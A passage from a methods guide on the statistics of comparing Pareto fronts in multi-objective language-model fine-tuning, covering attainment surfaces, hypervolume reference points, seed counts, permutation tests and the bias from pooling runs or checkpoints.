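One of the three models leaning to harmlessness attains the goal (0.3, 0.6), as do two of the three even models, but none of the models leaning to helpfulness does. The formula therefore gives a new front a 1 − (2/3)·(1/3)·1 = 7/9, or about 78%, chance of attaining it. With the original grouping, all three fronts attain the goal, which would suggest that a new front is almost certain to attain it too. But seed 2's even model misses the goal, and its front attains it only because the one successful model leaning to harmlessness happens to be in the same row.

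The formula also applies to larger experiments and uses the runs better than an arbitrary grouping does. It is suitable only if the runs are independent.

### What three seeds can resolve

With three seeds, the attainment function can take only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The 25% surface therefore bounds the region attained by at least one seed, and the 75% surface bounds the region attained by all three, so the interquartile band covers the full range from best to worst. The band needs at least five seeds to exclude both extremes. With five, its edges are the surfaces attained by at least two and at least four seeds.

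Estimates from three seeds are also rough. If half of all possible seeds would attain a goal, all three observed seeds will attain it one time in eight. A goal that 80% of seeds would attain falls outside the two-of-three surface about 10% of the time. By the usual 95% formula for a proportion, a team may need close to 100 seeds to estimate α at one goal to within 10 percentage points. That many runs is normal for fast optimisation algorithms but impractical for most language-model training.

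Attainment surfaces are still useful with three to five seeds because they describe exactly the runs a team has. However, the 50% surface from three seeds is only a rough estimate of the median of all possible fronts. Drawing the individual fronts as thin lines behind the surfaces helps readers see how few there are.

### Software for attainment surfaces and an example of their use

*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) provides code that calculates and draws attainment surfaces. An R package already existed, but Watanabe found no major package for Python, the language of most machine-learning research. The code takes every run's scores, finds the fronts, and calculates the exact surfaces for the levels the user requests. It can draw several surfaces as separate lines, or one as a central line with a shaded band between two others.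 OptunaHub, a platform for sharing optimisation code, now includes the tool.

Watanabe wants researchers to plot more than hypervolume because a small spread in hypervolume can mislead. In one of Watanabe's examples, where lower scores are better, one objective ranges only from 0 to 0.00001 while the reference point is at 1.1. A result among the best 1% on that objective changes the hypervolume by less than a thousandth of a percent. Runs could therefore differ greatly on that objective and still have almost identical hypervolumes.

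Anyone who uses the tool for a language-model front needs to check two settings. By default, it assumes that lower scores are better, but higher rewards are usually better. Failing to change this default is an easy mistake to miss, because models that trade one objective for the other are undominated whether higher or lower scores are better. The plot would still show steps, but on the wrong side of the points.

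Rounding can also produce the wrong levels when there are few seeds. Watanabe's example has 50 runs and rounds the quartile levels down to 12, 25 and 37. With three seeds, the same code would give levels 0, 1 and 2. Level 0 is meaningless, and the line labelled as the median would show the surface reached by at least one seed instead of at least two. Entering levels 1, 2 and 3 directly avoids both problems.

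In *HW-GPT-Bench*, Sukthanker, Zela and colleagues (2024) plotted attainment surfaces to compare eight methods that search for good language-model architectures by varying features such as the number of layers. The objectives were perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and either energy use or latency (response time) on particular hardware. They ran each method four times. Random search varied more between runs than the other methods, and its worst results included models with relatively high energy use.

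The four runs behind these surfaces differ in the random choices of the search and in the simulated noise of the hardware measurements, so the surfaces don't measure variation between training seeds. Training even one architecture from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Sukthanker and colleagues trained large networks that contain the smaller ones and used predictors to estimate the scores. The experiment does show that attainment surfaces let readers compare eight methods, which would be hard with 32 separate fronts.

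Another of their plots shows measurement noise on its own. They measured each architecture's latency up to 10 times and its energy use up to 50 times, then drew three fronts, using a random measurement of each architecture, the best measurements and the worst. The best and worst fronts are outer limits, much wider than the range one would expect from repeating the measurements once, because they assume that every architecture got its best or worst result at the same time. For a fine-tuned language model, the equivalent plot would show evaluation error, which would need a separate band from the one for seeds.

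### Three or more objectives in pairwise panels

With three objectives, papers often use a separate panel for each pair. Every panel leaves out one objective, so a model can look dominated when it isn't. Suppose two models score (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In the panel for helpfulness and harmlessness, the second model appears to dominate the first. But the first scores much higher on honesty, so neither dominates the other.

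With three objectives, two-objective panels can mislead even a reader who checks all of them. Suppose one model scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and three others score (0.6, 0.6, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.6). The first model looks dominated in every panel because a different model beats it in each, but no model beats it on all three objectives. The panels also make the goal (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) look attainable, since each shows a model at (0.6, 0.6), although no model reaches 0.6 on all three objectives. Attainment surfaces drawn separately for each panel have the same flaw.

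One simple remedy is to find the undominated models using all the objectives and mark them in every panel, even where they appear dominated. Another is to set a minimum for the third objective and draw the surfaces for the other two using only the models that meet it. With a minimum honesty of 0.5, the model at (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) drops out and no longer seems to dominate the more honest one. Several panels with different minimums show how the trade-off changes, and each is an exact slice through the three-objective attainment function.

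The surfaces can also be drawn in three dimensions, but Watanabe left this out of the tool because they are hard to interpret. Watanabe warns that compressing the scores into two dimensions can distort the geometry that makes a front readable. Emmerich and Deutz suggest using colour or marker shape to show a few additional objectives.

### When one objective reaches its ceiling

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots pairs of objectives in separate panels for models that solve mathematics problems. Its methods adjust the rewards during training to improve accuracy, brevity and clarity. An answer earns the clarity reward if it contains explicit reasoning steps, detected from words such as "first" and "second". In several panels, including those for accuracy and clarity with Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, the front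 consists of a single point.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect. Clarity quickly approached its maximum and then hardly varied, so the points on the front overlapped in these panels. If every model has the same clarity, the most accurate one dominates the others in that panel, and there is no trade-off to plot. Lu and colleagues found a more useful trade-off between accuracy and response length.

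When scores on one objective are near the ceiling, noise alone can also produce a front. Suppose that, on 500 test problems, one model has an accuracy of 0.84 and a clarity of 0.980, while another has 0.83 and 0.982. Both are on the front, but the second is there only because it gave one more clear answer, and it could easily drop off the front on another set of problems. In such a panel, a single point on the front is therefore not evidence of consistency across seeds, nor do two or three points show a trade-off.

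Plotting the share of unclear answers on a logarithmic scale would make small differences visible, because a fall from 2% to 1% takes up as much space as a fall from 20% to 10%. Watanabe's tool supports logarithmic scales. However, a logarithmic scale also magnifies evaluation error, and it can't show a model with no unclear answers, which could be a problem here because one training set-up had an average clarity of 1.000.

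The points in these panels come from checkpoints saved during training, so their spread doesn't show variation between seeds. Lu and colleagues ran each set-up that used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a constant learning rate three times. Runs with the same settings improved at noticeably different speeds, especially in brevity and clarity, but they reported only the run that converged fastest. Selecting runs the same way for every method makes the comparison fairer, but it removes the variation between seeds from the plot. Plotting all three runs for each method as thin lines would have shown that variation without further training.

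### Which display suits which design

The best display depends mainly on which models came from the same run and on how many seeds there are:

| Design | Suitable display | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with three or four seeds | All the points, with a step line per seed if the models belong together | Ellipses and quartile bands need more seeds |
| Scalarised training, independent runs | Points for each preference weighting, with ellipses from about ten seeds; surfaces from all combinations | Lines per seed would group the models arbitrarily |
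| Scalarised training, same seed for all weightings | A thin line per seed behind the 50% surface | The models may vary together |
| Parameter interpolation | A line for each pair of endpoint runs, with the endpoints marked | All the points between depend on the same two runs |
| One run for a whole front, as in HaM or a model that takes preference weights as input | A thin line per seed, with attainment surfaces from five seeds | Each run produces a complete front |
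| Evolutionary search or saved checkpoints | Attainment surfaces | The points of different runs have no natural partners to average |

When a front is made by interpolating between the parameters of two models, error bars at each point would wrongly suggest that each point had its own training run. A developer with three independent runs for each objective can instead form nine pairs and draw nine fronts without further training. The developer should state in the caption that these fronts come from only six runs.

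Researchers can make up for the limits of any plot by publishing each model's scores with its seed and preference weights. From a table of means and standard deviations, such as the one Zheng and colleagues give for their code models, readers can draw crosses but not ellipses or attainment surfaces.

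## When is one method's front better than another's?

Retraining two methods with new seeds can reverse the order of their fronts, even when the fronts look clearly different on a plot. Emmerich and Deutz's lecture notes give a strict definition of "better" for two individual fronts. Front A is better than front B if the fronts are not identical and, for every model in B, A has a model that matches or beats it on all objectives. A larger hypervolume for A doesn't establish that A is better, and only rules out that B is better. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) showed in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* that no single number per front, or finite combination of such numbers, can establish that one front is better.

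Their analysis assumes one run per method. They note that comparing methods over several runs means comparing the distributions of the numbers, which is a statistical question.

### The training run is the unit to repeat

A claim about a method concerns what it will produce the next time someone trains with it. The sample size is therefore the number of training runs, as Mendi and Bent concluded, not the number of test prompts or points on an interpolated front.

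A researcher who accounts for variation between prompts but not between seeds will find many differences between methods that don't exist. In the Greek reasoning runs, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points, while the choice of test items alone suggested about 1.7. If someone compares two identical methods with one run each and uses only the 1.7, a gap above 1.96 × √2 × 1.7, or about 4.7 points, counts as significant at the 5% level. But if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.4 between seeds, chance produces a gap that large in about 45% of comparisons. With ten times as many test items, the threshold falls to 1.5 points and the error rate rises to about 81%, because a larger test detects smaller differences between runs, and even runs of the same method nearly always differ.

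Repeated measurements along one training run cause the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with the same settings on a simulated running robot, split into two groups of five. A t-test across the whole training curve gave p = 0.0016, although the groups differed only in their seeds. Each group's curve may have hundreds of points, but they all come from the same five runs.

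If a method needs several runs to produce one front, each repeat has to redo all of them. If the claim is also meant to hold for a retrained reward model, each repeat has to retrain the reward model too.

### The difference in hypervolume, with an interval

Hypervolume reduces each seed's front to one number, so one can compare two methods as one would compare any two averages:

1. Before training, fix the test prompts, the scaling of each objective and the reference point.
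2. Train each method with several seeds and test all the models on the same prompts.
3. Calculate one hypervolume per seed.
4. Subtract one method's mean from the other's and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

The method in the invented example had hypervolumes of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.45, measured from (0, 0). Suppose a rival method produces these fronts:

| | Leaning to harmlessness | Even | Leaning to helpfulness | Hypervolume |
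|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.45 |
| Seed 2 | (0.5, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.46 |
| Seed 3 | (0.5, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.65) | (0.7, 0.55) | 0.47 |

The means are 0.44 and 0.46, and both standard deviations are 0.01. A 95% interval for the difference is

difference ± t* · √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of seeds. The multiplier t* comes from the t-distribution and grows as samples get smaller. Here it is 2.78 instead of the 1.96 for very large samples, so the interval is 0.02 ± 2.78 × 0.0082, or −0.003 to 0.043. The data are compatible with no difference at all, but also with a lead of nearly a tenth of the first method's area.

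Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting intervals like this one instead of a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". Readers often take "not significant" to mean that two methods are equal, which the example's interval doesn't support. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other. In the example, the rival wins eight of the nine possible pairings and ties one. For several published claims of improvement in reinforcement learning, they found a probability of only 50–70%.

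The formula comes from Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend this test for comparing algorithms, but it assumes that the scores are roughly normal. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked that assumption by training two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About 68% of the resulting distributions departed significantly from normality. Some were skewed, and others had two peaks because some runs succeeded and others failed. Scores from language-model fine-tuning may be closer to normal, but three seeds are far too few to check.

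### What three seeds against three can show

A permutation test does not assume that scores are normally distributed. If the two methods were the same, the labels "first method" and "rival" would be arbitrary, and all 20 ways of dividing the six hypervolumes into two groups of three would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

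The rival has the three highest hypervolumes, but its lowest, 0.45, ties with the first method's highest. Swapping the tied values leaves the rival's lead at 0.02, so two of the 20 divisions produce that lead, and the one-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Counting equally large leads in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.20.

Even a perfect result would not have been much stronger. If every rival front had beaten every front of the first method, only the observed division and its mirror image would have been so extreme, for a two-sided p-value of 2/20. Three seeds against three can therefore never give a two-sided value below 0.10, however large the gap. The limit falls quickly with more seeds:

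| Seeds per method | Ways to divide the runs | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

The bootstrap, another way to avoid assuming normality, fails badly here. It repeatedly draws three values, with replacement, from each method's three hypervolumes and records how much the difference between the methods varies. In the example, the middle 95% of the differences run from 0.007 to 0.033. This range is poor evidence that the rival is better, because the bootstrap can only reuse the six observed values. Even the draw least favourable to the rival, with 0.45 picked all three times for both methods, gives a difference of zero, so no draw could have put the first method ahead.

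Colas and colleagues measured false positives by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of the same algorithm. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a significant difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rate for Welch's test was closer to 5%, but still above it. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

### How many seeds are enough?

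Before training, one can estimate how many seeds it takes to detect a difference of a given size. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds, the same for both methods, and let δ be the true difference. With n seeds per method, the difference between the means has a standard error of σ·√(2/n). For a two-sided result at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore

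δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ · √(2/n)

n = 2 · 2.8² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 · (σ/δ)²

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, applies the formula to runs whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 100. That standard deviation comes from one practitioner's experiments, so other teams need to measure their own. They need to measure it between training seeds, because the variation between checkpoints of one run, or between test prompts, would give a meaningless answer.

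For the invented example, with σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the rule gives four seeds per method, which is too few. The derivation uses a critical value of 1.96, but the critical value for a t-test with four seeds per method is 2.45. The test therefore has only about a 65% chance of detecting the difference, and six seeds per method are needed to raise that above 80%.

The estimate of σ causes a larger error. Even with both methods' seeds pooled, a 95% interval for σ runs from about 0.006 to 0.029, and the formula gives two seeds per method at the lower end and 33 at the upper. Colas and colleagues also note that small samples underestimate the standard deviation on average. In one of their examples, a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs reduced the recommended number of seeds from 17 to 7. They suggest doing 20 pilot runs and using more seeds than the formula gives. Few teams can produce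 20 pilot fronts from a large language model, but they can at least treat the formula's answer as a minimum.

Reducing σ sometimes takes less compute than adding seeds. Verma found that 4-bit training had about a third of the standard deviation of the usual 16-bit training, which cut the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. The lower deviation doesn't make 4-bit training better. Verma had also claimed that it matched 16-bit training in quality, but withdrew the claim because it came from a single seed.

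### When seeds may be paired

If both methods use the same seeds, they can be compared seed by seed, provided that runs with the same seed really have something in common. If a lucky seed helps both methods, subtracting one result from the other cancels the luck, which can make the comparison much more precise.

In the example, the rival leads by exactly 0.02 in each of the three rows, so a paired interval would have no width. If the same rival runs were listed in reverse order, the leads would be 0.04, 0.02 and 0, and the paired interval would run from −0.030 to 0.070. With arbitrary labels, the paired result depends on the order in which the runs are listed.

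Pairing is justified when the two fronts in a pair share a trained component that changes from pair to pair. For example, a developer might retrain the reward model for each repeat and use it for both methods, or start both methods from the same fine-tuned model. If two methods differ only in how they combine the same endpoint models, their fronts are not independent, so the comparison has to be paired.

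Using the same seed number is a much weaker reason. Two algorithms may use the generator's random numbers for different purposes, and even the competition entry that reused four seeds for one system showed little sign that the effects of chance cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues note that giving every algorithm the same seeds doesn't solve the problem either, because some seeds may favour one algorithm.

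Pairing can also widen the interval when there are few seeds. With three seeds, a paired interval estimates the spread from only three differences, so its multiplier is 4.30 instead of 2.78. The paired interval is typically shorter only if the correlation between the two methods' hypervolumes is above roughly 0.55. With five seeds, a correlation of about 0.3 is enough. The permutation test for pairs swaps the two labels within each pair. Three pairs allow only eight arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, and a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

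### Fronts whose points come from independent runs

If every preference weighting has its own independent runs, the seed labels are arbitrary, and one should average the hypervolume over all 27 combinations of runs. This lowers the first method's mean hypervolume from 0.44 to 0.43 and leaves the rival's at about 0.46.

Resampling should follow the same structure. Agarwal and colleagues face a similar problem with algorithms that they train separately on each of many games, and they resample the runs for each game independently. For a front, the preference weightings take the place of the games:

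1. For each method and each preference weighting, draw as many runs as there were, with replacement, from that weighting's runs only.
2. Calculate the method's mean hypervolume over all combinations of the drawn runs.
3. Record the difference between the methods, and repeat a few thousand times.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded differences. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on 26 games, such intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three. A front with three preference weightings has far fewer groups to draw from, so there is little reason to expect its intervals to be more reliable.

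A permutation test benefits more from this design. With three weightings and three runs per method at each, the experiment has 18 independent runs, and one can swap them between the methods separately within each weighting. This gives 20³ = 8,000 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8,000, compared with 2/20 when swapping whole fronts. If runs for different weightings share a seed that affects them all, this calculation is invalid and one must swap whole fronts. If all the runs share one reward model, the calculation can still be valid, but the result applies only to that reward model.

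### Testing every preference weighting

Researchers often want to know where on the front a method is better, so they test each preference weighting separately. With eleven weightings and a 5% significance level for each test, two identical methods would differ significantly at one or more weightings in about 43% of experiments, if the tests are independent. If the researchers test helpfulness and harmlessness separately at each weighting, and all 22 tests are independent, the figure rises to 68%.

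Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For eleven tests, the threshold is 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. A permutation test with five seeds per method can't produce a p-value that low, so at least six are needed.

The correction for multiple tests is too strict for an interpolated front, because neighbouring points depend on the same two runs and their tests are nearly redundant. One solution is to make a single test of the whole front the main result and report the results at each weighting as description.

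### When the reference point decides the winner

The fronts of the two invented methods cross. The rival's front is better in the middle, but the first method has models at both ends that none of the rival's models match. In all nine pairings of their seeds, neither method's front is better than the other's in the strict sense.

The epsilon indicator measures how far two fronts are from a clear result. It is the smallest amount that, added to every score of one front, would make it match or beat the other everywhere. For the two seed-1 fronts, this amount is 0.1 for the rival and 0.2 for the first method. Emmerich and Deutz explain that a front is better only if it needs nothing added and the other does.

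When fronts cross, the hypervolume depends on how much the ends count, and the reference point determines that. Lowering the reference point by 0.1 on both objectives adds a strip of width 0.1 along each axis. Each strip is as long as the front's highest score on that objective. The two highest scores add up to 1.6 for every seed of the first method, but only 1.4 for the rival, so each such step moves the comparison by 0.02 in the first method's favour:

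| Reference point | Mean, first method | Mean, rival | Rival's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.13) | 0.323 | 0.358 | 0.035 | 0.012 to 0.058 |
| (0, 0) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 | −0.003 to 0.043 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.023 to 0.023 |
| (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.043 to 0.003 |

The same 18 models can support a clear win for the rival, a tie, or a probable win for the first method. The intervals don't reflect this ambiguity, because they cover only the variation between seeds.

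The reference point (0.02, 0.13) in the first row follows Lee and colleagues' rule. Because that rule uses the lowest and highest scores of all the models, the result depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Adding one poor baseline model that scored −0.1 on both objectives would move the reference point to (−0.2, −0.2) and reverse the ranking of the two original methods.

Watanabe advises setting the reference point close to the worst scores that matter. Rescaling an objective doesn't change how fronts rank if the reference point is rescaled too, since this multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor. A team can base the reference point on a pilot run or on the lowest scores it would accept in a deployed model, and choose it before seeing the results. If other plausible reference points change which front wins, the team should report that too.

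### Comparing attainment functions

Methods can also be compared without a reference point, by counting how often each attains particular goals. In the example, all three of the rival's fronts attain (0.4, 0.7), and none of the first method's do. Only the first method attains (0.8, 0.3), with two of its fronts.

Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, used this idea in a statistical test. They ran two versions of an evolutionary algorithm 21 times each, combined all 42 fronts and drew their joint 50% attainment surface. At each point of that surface, they used a median test to compare how many fronts from each version reached it. At the 95% confidence level, the second version was better at the extremes of the trade-off and worse in the middle. At 99%, its disadvantage in the middle was no longer significant. They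 warn that tests at neighbouring points depend on one another, and that running so many tests makes the overall significance level hard to state.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov-type test, which they also suggest, can combine all the goals into one statistic:

D = largest value of | α₁(z) − α₂(z) | over all goals z

Here α₁ and α₂ are the two attainment functions. The p-value is the fraction of all possible regroupings of the whole fronts in which D is at least as large as observed. It needs no correction for the number of goals, because D is already the maximum over the plot.

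In the example, D is 1, reached at the goal (0.4, 0.7). Only 2 of the 20 groupings give a D of 1, the original and the one with the two methods swapped, so p = 0.10. This is the lowest p-value possible with three seeds per method, so the test shows as clear a difference as it can, even though the methods' hypervolumes overlap.

The test does not show which method is better. Colas and colleagues reject the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a way to rank algorithms for the same reason. A low p-value has to be reported with a plot of where each attainment function is higher. When the fronts cross, that plot may be the most complete answer to which method is better.

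### Comparing expected utility

A developer who knows roughly what users want can compare the methods by how well they serve those users. For a user who puts preference weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, a front is worth the score of its best model for that user:

U(w) = largest value of w·x + (1 − w)·y over the front's models (x, y)

Averaging U(w) over the users gives one number per seed, so the same intervals and permutation tests apply. If users' values of w are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first method's three fronts average 0.665, 0.677 and 0.691, and the rival's average 0.642, 0.650 and 0.658. Every seed of the first method now scores higher than every seed of the rival. The mean difference is 0.028, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.054.

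The rival loses because it has no model that suits users who care mostly about one objective. If all users weighted the objectives equally, it would be slightly ahead, at 0.608 against 0.600. So the average depends on an assumption about how users weight the objectives. A developer can discuss that assumption and perhaps collect data on it, whereas few people have an opinion about a reference point. Expected utility also ignores any model in an inward dent of the front, although users who need a minimum level of harmlessness might choose that model.

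Hypervolume, with the origin as reference point, slightly favours the rival, while expected utility over all preference weights favours the first method. A researcher who calculated both and then chose one could present either method as the winner. Verma describes a real comparison of techniques for stabilising training in which one technique led on validation accuracy at step 40, but another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. Verma advises choosing the measure and the training budget before the comparison starts, and reporting any additional measures for every method.

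### Does a large, consistent gap need a test?

A significance test sometimes adds little when one method has a big lead. With two models kept on HelpSteer, PALM's worst-case gap was 0.31 lower than the uniform baseline's, with a t-interval over the three seeds of 0.26 to 0.37. The permutation test's p-value can't go below 0.10 even here, but the lead is so large compared with the spread across seeds that only very unusual distributions would overturn the result.

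To tell whether a lead is large compared with the spread across seeds, one has to measure the spread. With a single run per method, one method will always lead, even if the two are identical. Winning in every run is also weaker evidence than it seems when there are few seeds. If two identical methods have two seeds each, both runs of one will beat both runs of the other a third of the time, and with three seeds each, all three runs of one will beat all three of the other a tenth of the time.

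A plot can show a convincing difference between two methods when there is none. Colas and colleagues show two learning curves from the same algorithm, each averaged over five seeds. The confidence intervals hardly overlap, and Welch's test gave p = 0.031.

Occasional failures are the hardest to spot. On one of Tanaka and Mahmood's control tasks, about 30% of PPO runs failed. An experiment with three seeds would include no failed runs about a third of the time. The method would then look both good and stable, and no calculation on those three seeds could reveal the problem.

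Verma accepts a single seed for some measurements, such as how fast a model generates text, where many measurements of one model can bound the error. A gain from training is different because the training run is the source of the uncertainty. Large gaps take the fewest runs to confirm. If the difference is three times the standard deviation between seeds, four runs per method will usually be enough, and the interval from those runs shows how large the advantage is likely to be.

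## What happens when the best runs are pooled into one front?

A team that trains with several seeds can pool the models from all of them and keep only the undominated ones. For the first method in the invented example, this pooled front contains four of the nine models: (0.3, 0.9), (0.5, 0.6), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.4). It traces the attainment surface for at least one seed, so its hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is 0.56, while the three separate fronts average 0.44. Pooling alone raises the hypervolume by about 27%, without any change to the method.

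Only one seed in three reaches any given corner of the pooled front, and no seed reaches more than two of the four corners. A developer who trains the method once is therefore unlikely to get a front like the pooled one.

### Why more candidates give a better front

With a single objective, pooling amounts to reporting the best run. If the runs of a method have normally distributed scores, the best one lies above the mean by this many standard deviations on average:

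| Number of runs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best run | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

In the Greek reasoning runs, the standard deviation between seeds was about 4.4 points. At that spread, the best of ten runs would typically score 6.8 points above the method's average and about 3 points above the best of three. If two methods are equally good, but one has ten runs and the other has three, the best run will come from the method with ten runs 10/13 of the time (77%), because each of the thirteen runs is equally likely to be the best.

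With two objectives, a model can reach the front through luck on either one. If ten runs use the same preference weights and their two scores are unrelated, then on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, of them are undominated. On a plot, these models slope down from left to right and look like a trade-off, although all ten runs were trained for the same balance.

Adding preference weightings also enlarges a front even without luck. If a method's models lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), three evenly spaced models cover an area of 0.25 and eleven cover 0.45, because smaller steps follow the line more closely. Users benefit from the extra choice, but when one method has three points and another has eleven, the difference in hypervolume is weak evidence of which method trains better models.

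### Fronts built from checkpoints

A single run can supply many candidates if the team scores the checkpoints it saves along the way, as Lu and colleagues did for their mathematics models. In one of their two methods, the program tests the model on validation problems after every training step and adds its scores to an archive if they increase the archive's hypervolume. It then multiplies the next step's rewards by

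0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the increase. Progress on the front therefore strengthens the training signal.

Lu and colleagues' main experiments used batches of 64 problems and 90 passes through a dataset of 500, which allows at most about 700 steps, and so about 700 candidate checkpoints, per run. The real number of candidates may be much lower. They don't state how many checkpoints they compared, and the ones on their fronts came on average from around steps 60 to 72.

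For each reinforcement-learning algorithm, the hypervolume-based method and the baseline with fixed preference weights have three reported runs each, one per preference weighting. The other method, which adjusts the preference weights during training, has one run. Merging the three baseline runs into one front gives the baseline about three times as many candidates as that method, so if the single run still comes out ahead, pooling can't be the reason.

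Tuning adds candidates that don't appear in the plots. Lu and colleagues tried four formulas for the reward multiplier, a term the baseline doesn't have. If all four were equally good, picking the one with the highest score would raise the result by about one standard deviation through luck. They picked the most stable one, so the gain from luck was probably smaller.

The result also depends on which baseline runs are included. With GRPO, the front from the method that adjusts its preference weights averages 0.836 for accuracy, 650 tokens per answer and 0.980 for clarity. The three baselines it is compared with are about as accurate but use 831 to 861 tokens. In the paper's other main comparison, which used a constant learning rate, a baseline with more weight on brevity and clarity averaged 0.837, 650 tokens and 0.970. Adding that baseline to the pool would remove most of the method's lead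 in these averages.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) also drew fronts from checkpoints in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*. They trained language models to answer correctly with few calls to tools such as a Python interpreter or a search system. Their method, ParetoPO, starts with a reward multiplier like the one above. After one pass through the data, it switches to ranking sampled answers by which ones dominate others.

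The number of checkpoints per front is not reported, and it probably differs between methods. ParetoPO trains until convergence, while the baselines use their own published recipes. If a program saves a checkpoint every 20 steps, a 400-step run supplies 20 candidates and a 200-step run supplies 10. If the checkpoints were independent and equally good, the longer run's best checkpoint would score a third of a standard deviation higher than the shorter run's best, on average.

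A front built from checkpoints also partly reflects the path that training took. ParetoPO's early checkpoints are efficient and its later ones more accurate, which gives it a broad front. A method that converges quickly leaves a tight cluster of checkpoints, even if training with other preference weights would have produced the trade-offs missing from its front.

To avoid over-emphasising "one lucky improvement" during training, Li and colleagues smooth the hypervolume gain by averaging each new gain with the previous smoothed value. A lucky gain of 0.08 counts as 0.04 at the first step, 0.02 at the next, 0.01 after that, and so on. These amounts add up to 0.08, so smoothing spreads the luck over several steps but doesn't remove it. The lucky checkpoint also stays in the archive, so later models count as progress only if they extend a front that includes its inflated scores.

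Their main results use preference weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for efficiency, which gave the highest accuracy of the five weightings they tried. On MATH500, the smaller model solved 80.0% of problems with these weights, against 77.8% for the most accurate baseline. Three other weightings gave 78.2% to 79.2%, so choosing one of them could have cut the lead to as little as 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. The fifth, which strongly favoured efficiency, gave 71.5%. Even the model at 78.2% dominates the most accurate baseline, because it also makes fewer tool calls per problem (0.8 against 2.1). The choice of weights mattered less on a set of general-knowledge questions, where the four weightings that did best on MATH500 gave 47.5% to 48.0% and the best baseline gave 44.4%.

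### How much a run moves between checkpoints

Extra checkpoints bring more luck only if scores go up and down during a run. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, measured something related. Their method divides the reward for an answer among its sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence, to make training more stable. They recorded the average absolute change in the PPO objective, the quantity that each update tries to increase, from one logged step to the next. Over three seeds, the averages were:

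| Training steps | Standard RLHF | S2T-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 0.01134 | 0.00101 |
| 5,000 to 6,000 | 0.01106 | 0.00719 |

Under standard RLHF, the PPO objective oscillated almost as much late in training as at the start. If helpfulness and harmlessness scores behave similarly, each late checkpoint could score unusually high because of a temporary fluctuation, even after the model has stopped improving on average. Pooling would then favour the less stable method even if each method contributed the same number of checkpoints. This evidence is indirect because the PPO objective is not a score on either axis of a front.

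The published ± values are up to 13 times the averages. The standard deviation of three non-negative numbers is at most √3 times their mean, so these values can't be the spread of three per-seed averages. They are probably the spread across individual steps, which would mean many small changes and a few large jumps.

Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so a hundred of them amount to far fewer than a hundred independent candidates. But a few dozen well-separated checkpoints are enough to raise the best score noticeably. If a model's score fluctuates around a plateau with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 independent checkpoints will on average score about 1.9 points above the plateau.

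### When the reference front comes from the same runs

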